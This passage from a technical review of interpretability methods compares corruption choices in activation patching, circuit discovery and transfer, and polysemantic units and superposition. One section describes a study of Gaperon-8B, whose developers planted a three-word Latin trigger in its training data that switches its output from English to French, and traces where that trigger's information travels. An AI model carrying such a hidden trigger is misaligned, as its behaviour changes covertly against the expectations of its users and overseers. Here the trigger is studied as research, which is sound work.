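They call this evidence tentative. A third corruption, replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Alice", would make the test stricter. The sentence would still be ordinary English, but no name would be repeated, so the change would remove the same information as noise does. If restoring the S-inhibition heads then brought full recovery, the shortfall under noise would have to come from the noise itself. If recovery again stopped at about half, it would be more likely that the S-inhibition heads don't carry all the information the name movers use.

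### Where the pattern does not hold

In some tasks, noise gave far messier results. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. With noise, head 6.1 appeared helpful when Zhang and Nanda scored by probability but harmful when they scored by logit difference. When they instead replaced 45 with 01, they found four heads that earlier studies had also found. Those studies had corrupted the year in the same way, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for replacement.

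For addition and subtraction, Zhang and Nanda found the opposite of the factual recall result. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two worked examples followed by an arithmetic problem to complete, and corrupted the two numbers in that problem. Replacing the numbers gave a sharper peak across the MLP layers than adding noise did, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same sharpness. We therefore can't infer from a sharp peak that a researcher used noise, or from a flat one that replacement removed an artefact.

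They recommend replacing words with similar ones whenever possible, and accept noise when the tokens can't be aligned or no similar word exists. They base this mainly on the argument that real prompts keep the network in states it normally enters, and less on which method gave tidier results.

### Later tests on larger models

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares noise with real words on Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a trigger in the training data. The trigger is three Latin words (nine tokens) that make the model switch from English to French. The clean prompt contains the trigger, which the team corrupted by replacing its embeddings with noise or its words with randomly chosen common English words such as "the" and "of". The noise had the same standard deviation as ordinary embeddings,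 a third of what Meng and colleagues used.

Even so, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases under noise. The team then restored the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and measured how much of the preference for French returned. From layer 7 onwards, recovery under the two corruptions differed by no more than about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. Someone who had used only noise would have concluded that almost no information about the trigger had reached the last token by layer 3.

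Kulumba and colleagues explain that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to combine information from the other trigger tokens, and that noise in those tokens disrupts this even after the last token is clean. They also warn that noise inflates estimates for early layers, but in their own comparison it greatly reduced the estimate at layer 3. Since the error can go either way, researchers can't correct for noise by discounting its results. The common words weren't a real sentence either. Nine of them in random order are also unusual text, although each word appears in the model's training data.

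*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think that noise does more than remove information. The researchers showed eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) two sentences and added noise to the activations for one of them. When asked which sentence had been perturbed, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more at some noise level, and most reached 100%. Over a range of noise levels, the models still answered at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences correctly. The noise must therefore leave a trace that a model can use while its understanding is mostly intact. This result may not fully apply to causal tracing, which adds noise once to the embeddings, because the researchers added it at every layer.

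### Images

A photograph has less obvious replacements than a word, so *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) added noise to image embeddings in BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. More noise didn't always lower performance, and the paper leaves the reason open. Noise also makes single measurements unstable, so *Where To Look?* (2026), which traces the image encoders of more recent models, uses ten runs for most of those models.

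*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of real images that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model had to choose between the two animals. The team patched activations at the tokens of the question, which is the same for both images, so the positions line up even though the photographs don't match pixel by pixel.

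With image pairs, the effects in BLIP and in a second model, LLaVA, were concentrated in the early and middle MLP layers, whereas with noise only the last MLP layer stood out. The team also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change one property of photographs, and in BLIP the edited images gave results much like those from the real pairs. This agreement is good evidence that the results don't depend on quirks of one set of photographs.

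Golovanevsky and colleagues also argue that image pairs must be better because earlier work had found middle layers to be important. That argument is weaker, since part of that earlier work, the study by Meng and colleagues, used noise. Noise made the middle layers stand out in GPT-2 but hid them in BLIP.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Noise has remained common, especially in work that builds on Meng and colleagues, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used it much recently. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) used it to study how irrelevant context leads models to wrong answers. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that write by filling in masked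 tokens. All three set the noise at three standard deviations. The diffusion study found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues: MLP layers at the last subject token and attention near the answer. This extends the finding to a new kind of model, but because the study also used noise, it can't show that the finding is independent of noise.

Noise is easier to justify when the researcher wants to corrupt a whole passage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how an analyst's written presentation affects a model's numerical estimate. Rewriting such a passage with the same number of tokens would be laborious, so the study adds noise to all of it and averages over ten draws. In some conditions the noise hardly changed the estimate, which leaves the denominator of the normalised effect close to zero. The ratio can then become very large, so the study caps extreme values.

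Other studies choose real inputs even when noise would be easier. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies why models miscount letters, pairs prompts with the same structure but different correct counts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that write equations to fit data, rejects noise and zeros because they take the model outside its usual range. It instead replaces activations with averages or with values from runs on related symbols.

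Even when the corrupted input is a real sentence, the patched run may be abnormal. One component has its value for the Eiffel Tower while the rest have values for the Colosseum, a combination that might never occur with any prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags patched activations that are far from the component's usual ones. This check wouldn't catch the mixture of landmarks, because the patched value comes from an ordinary prompt and is normal by itself. A researcher would have to run the same check on the layers after the patch.

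MIB, a benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits, provides fixed counterfactual inputs so that individual researchers don't have to choose the corruption. These inputs are real prompts with a controlled change. Each indirect object sentence has eight counterfactuals, and every name is a single token, so the positions always match. To compare circuits, MIB uses the counterfactual that replaces the second mention of the subject with an unrelated third name, as in the "Alice" sentence.

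## Which property should the corrupted input change?

When the corrupted input is a real sentence rather than noise, we still have to choose which words to change. If a component has the same activation on both inputs, patching it has exactly zero measured effect, however much the model depends on it. Patching therefore finds only components that carry the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any component that represents the fact that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because both are true of both prompts.

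Besides swapping the landmark or the language in their prompt about the Colosseum, they suggest changing the attribute it asks for. One prompt then ends with "the city of" and the other with "the country of", and patching between them traces how the model selects the attribute to recall. An attention head that only carries the word "city" or "country" to the last position would score zero when the landmark changes, but might have the highest score when the attribute changes.

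The output measure also has to suit the change. The answer to both the English and Italian prompts is Rome, so switching between them would barely change the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". The researcher would need to compare the logits for "Rome" and "Roma" instead.

### Changing the names in one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The table shows only the three names in each corrupted version.

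| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching can trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Alice … John | One name, with the same structure | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer and its place in the sentence | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, which stays in second place | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
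| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components specific to this task, such as those that detect the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the relevant components |

The second and third rows both change the answer to "John", but only the second also changes the answer's position in the sentence. A head that directs later heads' attention to the second name has the same output for the clean sentence and for "Mary and John … Mary", so comparing these two sentences can't reveal that head.

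To trace position alone, a researcher could use "Mary and John … John", where the answer is still "Mary" but now comes first. The usual normalised score fails here because the model favours "Mary" in both runs, leaving no gap to restore. But a component that carried only the position would still have a visible effect, because patching it from this sentence into the clean one would direct the model to the first name there, "John", which is the wrong answer to both sentences.

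Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of which names to corrupt affects the results in GPT-2 small. When they replaced the third name with "Mary", they found three of the four known S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers, which copy the answer. They then kept the third name and replaced the first two with random ones, as in "Alice and Bob … John". With the logit difference as the score, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the first two names gave the same result, so in this task, which names they corrupted mattered more than how they corrupted them.

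The words available in each corrupted prompt largely explain the difference. Because "Alice and Bob … John" doesn't contain "Mary", restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect attention but can't bring the name back. A restored name mover writes "Mary" directly. When only the third name changes, "Mary" is still in the sentence, so redirecting attention is enough. Restoring a name mover should help here too, but the strong S-inhibition heads may have widened the spread of effects enough that two name movers fell below the threshold of two standard deviations.

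They recommend corrupting different tokens when the task allows it. Someone who used just one of these corruptions would have described only half of the circuit and might not have suspected the other half existed.

### Two ways to corrupt a multiple-choice question

A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to choose an option and then produce the letter that labels it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used two corruptions to separate these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of their questions states that an object is white and asks for its colour. The corruptions work like this, leaving out the other two options:

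| Prompt | First option | Second option | Correct letter | Position of "white" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | (A) white | (B) grey | A | first |
| Letters swapped | (B) white | (A) grey | B | first |
| Colours swapped | (A) grey | (B) white | B | second |

Both corruptions change the correct letter, but only swapping the colours moves the correct option. Wong and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

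They patched the residual stream at the line break after an option. The options no longer line up after a swap, so they could be matched by colour ("white" to "white") or by letter (A to A). When the letters were swapped, either method restored at least 70% of the clean answer's logit in both models. When the colours were swapped, matching by colour restored 70% in Llama and 71% in Qwen, while matching by letter restored only 18% in Llama but 91% in Qwen. Testing only the letter swap would have hidden most of this difference between the models.

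Wong and colleagues also patched a single direction that indicates whether the preceding option is the correct one. Matching by letter restored between 38% and 87% of the clean logit, while matching by colour restored almost nothing or made it worse. They interpret this as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter, but the near-zero results have a simpler explanation. Matching by colour copies the value from the correct option in one prompt to the correct option in the other. If the direction does indicate correctness, those values are already about equal, so the patch changes almost nothing. Matching by letter copies the value from a correct option to an incorrect one, so it can change the answer.

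### Noising, denoising and logic gates

The direction of patching also affects which components a researcher finds. When a component needs signals from two earlier components (an AND gate), noising finds both inputs and denoising finds neither. When either signal is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. In a transformer, an AND gate may arise when a later component depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate when two components do the same job in parallel. For example, GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which take over when a researcher ablates one of the usual name movers. All of Zhang and Nanda's experiments used denoising, so a head that helps only in combination with another could be missing from their results, whichever names they changed.

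Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". With two random words as the corrupted input, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation already includes everything the earlier components contributed. A successful denoising result therefore doesn't mean that the patched component produces the behaviour alone.

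A different corrupted input can remove this limitation. If only "Nobel" changes, the AND gate's other input, "Peace", stays intact in the corrupted run, so restoring the head restores the answer. Changing only "Peace" would then show which components depend on that word.

Path patching, which changes an activation only on its way to one particular component, gives a more detailed picture. Denoising only has to restore a cross-section of the circuit, which in the invented example is two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. When noising everything outside the circuit, the researcher has to leave the whole circuit clean, including a third path from the head to the neuron.

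### Narrow changes to explore, wide ones to confirm

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model. A narrow change leaves most of the inputs to each gate intact, which helps with denoising's tendency to find too few components. It means fewer components differ between the runs, which helps with noising's tendency to find too many. Changing only one property also makes it easier to work out what a component tracks.

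To confirm a circuit, the researcher noises every component outside it at once and checks that the model still gives the right answer. The corrupted prompts for this test should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Suppose someone proposes a circuit for naming the city a landmark is in, and tests it only by changing the landmark. The components that select a city instead of a country have the same activations in both runs, so noising them has no effect, and the circuit would pass the test even if it left them out.

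### Four ways to spoil a repeat

Two corruptions could change the same property and still identify different components. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Induction Meets Biology*, a study of protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models treat each amino acid as a token and learn to fill in hidden ones. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, so if an amino acid is hidden in one copy, the model can look it up in the other. They looked for the circuit that does this in ESM-3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

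They corrupted the copy without the gap, and compared four ways of doing so:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it, which usually has similar chemistry;
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones;
- shuffling the segment;
- hiding all of it.

Before looking for circuits, they applied the same kinds of damage to an unrelated segment at the same distance from the gap. This harmed the predictions much less than damaging the repeat did, so the harm depended on which segment was damaged.

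For each corruption, Pomerants and colleagues ranked attention heads and MLPs by an estimate of their patching effects, then added them in order until the circuit was faithful enough. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit retains:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(none))

Here *m*(circuit) is the model's performance when every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the corrupted run, *m*(none) is its performance when all components do, and *m*(full) is the intact model's performance. The team measured performance as the log probability of the correct amino acid and required *F* to be at least 0.85.

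The choice among the four corruptions mainly changed the size of the circuit. Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave circuits that were the smallest or tied for the smallest, and the other circuits largely contained these and added more components. Circuits found with one corruption also stayed about as faithful when evaluated with another.

A likely reason for the smaller size is that similar amino acids match the originals more closely. A component that tracks a general chemical property changes little when a similar amino acid replaces the original, but it may change a lot when the segment is hidden. The closer control excludes such components if they don't help the model copy the answer.

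The selection of individual neurons depended somewhat more on the corruption. About 83% of the important neurons found with similar replacements also appeared when the researchers shuffled the segment. Among neurons that responded to biological categories, such as chemically similar amino acids, the overlap was 73.5%. Some of this variation may come from the choice of samples rather than the corruption. Over five runs with different samples and the same corruption, the researchers selected 9,461 neurons at least once, but only 3,394 of them in four or more runs. They used only those 3,394 in their analysis.

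All four corruptions remove the match between the two copies but keep the gap to be filled. They all test the same thing, so their agreement doesn't conflict with what Zhang and Nanda found when they changed different names.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Even with a fixed corruption rule, the choice of words can change the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a meaningless copying task. The clean input contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. In the corrupted input, new random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no cue to copy the target.

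The researchers drew all the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a control mixture of the bands. They took three separate samples for each of these five conditions and found a circuit for each sample in each of five Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. To find each one, they removed a connection if replacing its signal with the corrupted one hardly changed the model's output.

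The circuits differed a great deal, and repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band changed them almost as much as switching to a different band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in every model, but never more than about three percentage points.

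Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences had any function by adding the connections that only one condition had selected to those that all five shared. Connections that specifically served rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was between 81% and 97% of the gain in the connections' own condition. In the four larger models, using only the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

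They also patched whole residual-stream vectors between inputs from different bands, just before the model's prediction. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched vector at least 94% of the time, and whether the vector came from the same band made almost no difference. This test doesn't use the discovered circuits, so it is independent evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words.

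The circuits were not fully interchangeable in the largest model, though. Circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words retained more connections. A circuit can evidently be incomplete for other inputs even if the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

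A failure to find separate mechanisms means little if the method couldn't have detected them, so the team added a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model has to copy an answer from the prompt or give the answer it has memorised for a query token, ignoring the rest of the prompt. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, and ablating the MLPs there impaired only the memorised answers.

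The same search then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections on average, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, not far above the 14% expected from their sizes. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the search can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler difference in a model trained on ordinary text.

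Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement and again found that connections selected for one band helped with others. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time, so the size difference is probably not a general effect of rare words.

### When examples of one task need different components

A third study seems at first to contradict this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four tasks, found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. They counted a failure when the circuit's faithfulness fell short of that of the version's own circuit by more than the variation expected from the test examples. They compared 136 pairs of versions in three models:

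| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Every circuit transferred when the task was completing a repeated sequence, which is the task closest to the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Most failures came from versions that changed more than the vocabulary, by adding a third person to the sentence, making it passive, or asking about an object at a different place in the list. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The instruction is the same in both cases, but the model probably finds objects partly by their position.

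Transfer can work in only one direction even when two tasks share a mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. The longer sum may need extra components. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of the connections in every case, so circuit size can't explain this result. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are stronger evidence for different mechanisms.

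Comparing the circuits' connections alone would not have distinguished partial transfer from full transfer. The median overlap was 45% for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 55% for pairs in which one did and 54% for pairs in which both did.

Rai and colleagues also show the risk of using examples that are too varied. They mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, two tasks whose circuits each fail on the other task, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 for addition and 0.70 for boxes, no worse than that of the separate circuits. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who saw only the high scores could have taken the combined circuit for a single mechanism. Testing on a wide range of prompts, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for confirmation,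 can therefore show that a circuit includes the necessary components, but not that those components work together on every example.

To address this, Rai and colleagues group the examples by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. This separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but in the remaining pairs the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

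These studies suggest a way to tell whether a new control changes the question or only the circuit found. The researcher can find a circuit with each control and evaluate it with the other. If the circuits overlap little but transfer well, as in the copying task, this suggests that they are different descriptions of one mechanism. Poor transfer in both directions suggests different mechanisms or different questions. The heads that Zhang and Nanda found by changing the third name would probably do badly on pairs that change the first two names, because they don't include two of the name movers. In the CircuitSteer test, none of the original sycophancy connections remained with Wikipedia controls and steering stopped working, which also suggests that the new controls changed the question.

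### Making and checking pairs automatically

Most methods of finding circuits need a corrupted input to pair with every clean one, and writing these by hand has limited many researchers to a few standard tasks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that builds the pairs from a user's own data. The user describes the data with a template, and the library produces the corrupted input, aligns it with the clean one and validates the pair. Earlier toolkits required users to supply both inputs.

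Two of the 13 methods in Seth and colleagues' library need only clean inputs, so they can be used when no suitable corrupted input exists. One of them learns which components it can suppress while the model still performs the task. This avoids choosing a property, but it loses the main advantage of a control, which is to exclude components that any English prompt needs. Those components are likely to remain in the result because the model can't do the task without them.

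Automatic checks can catch misaligned pairs, which would otherwise put activations in the wrong places, but they can't determine what the researcher wants to know. For example, "John and Mary … Mary" and "Mary and John … Mary" both match the clean sentence token for token, and both change the right answer to "John". A program that checked only alignment and answers would accept either one, although only the pair in which the answer changes position can reveal a component that tracks that position.

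## What do polysemantic units do to the result?

Even a control that differs from the target in only one property can select units that do much more than the capability requires. The contrast shows how a unit responds to that property, but not what else it responds to. Many units are polysemantic, and their other responses may be unrelated to the capability. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite examples from an image classifier in which one neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

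### More features than dimensions

The best-known explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. They called this superposition. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but more than two when each feature was rarely active.

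Five directions fit into two dimensions most evenly as the points of a pentagon, 72° apart:

| Feature | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which the non-linear step removes small amounts of interference but shrinks the true values. The method fails when features are active together. If features 2 and 5 are both active, the reading for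 feature 1 is 0.62, so subtracting 0.31 still leaves a false reading of 0.31.

The horizontal unit responds to all five features and the vertical unit to four, so no control could show that either is "the unit for feature 2". The network does have a direction for feature 2, but it lies between the two units.

Units can also be polysemantic when a layer has enough dimensions to represent every feature without interference. For example, two features at right angles don't interfere in a two-unit layer, but if their directions lie at 45° to the units' axes, both units respond to both features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture determines the coordinate axes and training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match.

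How well features line up with units probably depends on where the units are. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The MLP's last matrix then mixes the neurons together and adds the result to the residual stream, where there is much less reason for a feature to line up with a coordinate. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. The language localiser of AlKhamissi and colleagues selects coordinates of the residual stream, so its units are likely to be more polysemantic than the MLP neurons that Han and colleagues selected.

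### Three units and two controls

Three invented units show how this affects a contrast. Suppose that the target property is sentence structure and the confound is the proportion of common words, and that each unit's activation is a weighted sum of the input's properties, as in the earlier formula:

| Unit | Weight on structure | Weight on arithmetic | Weight on common words | Score when only structure changes | Score when common words change too |
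| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

With a perfect control, units 1 and 2 have the same score. But if later layers use unit 2 for arithmetic, ablating it harms arithmetic as well as grammar. A perfect control excludes every unit that doesn't respond to structure, but it can't exclude a unit that responds to structure and something else. This may be one reason ablating the arithmetic localiser's units harmed social tasks in the experiment by Jamaa and colleagues.

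Unit 3 has the opposite problem. With a control such as a list of non-words, structure and common words both increase by 1 from control to target, so the unit's two responses cancel and the comparison misses it. Activation patching between the same inputs would also miss it, because its activation is the same in both. The unit can still matter for grammar, because its activation rises to 3 in a grammatical sentence made of rare words, and the model may rely on it there. Finding it requires a condition that separates the two properties, such as Jabberwocky, which has structure but few common words.

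The *t* score divides by the spread, which changes the ranking somewhat. Suppose each unit's activation has a standard deviation of 1 for unrelated reasons, and there are 100 inputs per condition. Units 1 and 2 then both have a *t* of about 21. If the amount of arithmetic in the inputs also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.4, unit 2's *t* falls to about 9.5. The *t* score therefore lowers the scores of polysemantic units, but only if their other properties vary within the localiser's inputs. Ordinary sentences contain little arithmetic, so a language localiser would hardly lower unit 2's score.

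The choice of ablation can also hide the problem. On an input with both structure and arithmetic, unit 2 has an activation of 8. Setting the activation to zero removes all 8, but replacing it with the unit's activation on a matched control, which has the same arithmetic and no structure, removes only 3. A researcher who used only the second ablation would not learn that the unit also serves arithmetic.

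### One word with two meanings

Some units may look polysemantic only because of how researchers group the inputs. A neuron that responds to sentences about lending and to sentences about riversides might be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests how common this is with 407 English words that have at least two distinct meanings. Its factorial design has four kinds of sentence pair: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. For each pair, it measures how similar the MLP neuron activations are at the word in question.

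In all nine models, which had from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as a ratio:

*R* = (one word, two meanings − synonyms) / (same word and meaning − unrelated words)

The effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning barely interacted, so we can treat them as additive. If sharing a word adds *f* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *m*, then *R* = (*f* − *m*)/(*f* + *m*), and the word's share of the total is (1 + *R*)/2. In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%.

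Part of this may come from recording at the ambiguous word itself. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "bank" in a sentence that begins "The bank was", it has no context to show which kind of bank is meant. BERT, which uses context from both directions, had a lower minimum for *R*, 0.21, but the word still mattered more than the meaning in every layer.

To correct the usual count of polysemantic neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa identified "form detectors", neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. They subtracted a penalty from each form detector's polysemanticity score. The penalty was *R* for the neuron's layer times the average score in that layer. In GPT-2, this reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and an average of 10.4% across all layers. They consider this a lower bound because they counted only the 50 strongest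 form detectors for each word.

They also ablated neurons in GPT-2 to test whether the distinction affects the output. Ablating neurons that preferred the second meaning of a word raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Ablating neurons that preferred the first meaning raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with that meaning, while ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64. The selectivity is therefore convincing only for the neurons that preferred the second meaning.

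A localiser can avoid selecting form detectors, which respond to a word whatever it means, by using the same words in both conditions. A localiser for finance units, for example, could include sentences about a savings bank in the targets and sentences about a river bank in the controls. A unit that responds to the word "bank" would respond equally to both, so this contrast would not select it, whereas the usual contrast between financial and other text would.

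### Adding controls for other capabilities

Researchers can screen out units like unit 2 by adding a second contrast, between inputs with and without arithmetic. Unit 2 scores 5 on this contrast and unit 1 scores 0, so subtracting the second score from the first gives 3 for unit 1 and −2 for unit 2. But this method only accounts for capabilities that the researcher thought to include, and each new contrast can introduce new confounds. If the model depends on unit 2 for grammar, leaving it out also makes the list of grammar units less complete, though more specific. If most of the units the model uses for grammar are like unit 2, few may remain on the list.

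Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tried removing shared parts from circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and indirect object identification, in five models. They first measured the specificity gap, which is the damage from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. These circuits shared many MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons and can serve many tasks. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points.

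They then took pairs of the coarser circuits and ablated only the components found in one but not the other. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, the ablation harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the intended one, or more. The rule for membership may explain some of this. A component had to rank in the top 10% on every one of a task's 1,000 examples, so a component that both tasks used could look exclusive to one because it missed the cutoff on a single example of the other. Excluding shared parts might work better with neurons, but too few neurons recurred across a task's examples to run the same test.

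### Sparse features in place of units

Another remedy is to replace the units with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder worked perfectly on the pentagon example, it would recover the five feature directions, and a contrast could then score those directions instead of the two units.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiment with sparse features in Gemma-2-2B. The gaps here are percentages of each task's original accuracy, and the last row shows how much of the circuit for one example belongs to the circuit for the whole task:

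| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | Sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average circuit size | tens | 2,242 | 226 |
| Overlap with one example's circuit | 91% to 100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |

Sparse features were no more specific than neurons. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, but the selection rule may account for much of that. For each example, the researchers kept the top 10% of all neurons, about 24,000. For features, they kept the top 10% of only those that differed between the clean and corrupted inputs, about 1,100 to 3,100. Comparing circuits of the same size would be fairer. The autoencoders also missed up to 53% of the variance in a layer, and the researchers did not ablate this remainder, so it may have still carried information about the task.

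Averaging over examples can also discard the features that matter most. In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log probability of the right name by at least 12, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name change from example to example. This can't be the whole explanation, because a feature gets a score only if it differs between the original and corrupted sentences, which have the same template.

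*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests specificity more directly by checking whether a method can change one variable without changing another. In its multiple-choice task, a model must track the right answer's position and its letter. Suppose the right answer is second, labelled B, in one question and fourth, labelled X, in another. Patching only the position from the second question into the first should make the model output D, the label of the first question's fourth option, and patching only the letter should make it output X. A patch that carries both will fail one of these tests.

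They compared ordinary coordinates, sparse features and directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions until patching along them has the intended effect. For the coordinates and the sparse features, they trained a mask that chose which ones to patch. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer on easy science questions, averaged over layers:

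| What they patched | Gemma-2-2B, letter | Gemma-2-2B, position | Llama-3.1-8B, letter | Llama-3.1-8B, position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS directions | 88% | 76% | 88% | 74% |
| Coordinates | 82% | 63% | 85% | 69% |
| Sparse features | 70% | 54% | 74% | 55% |

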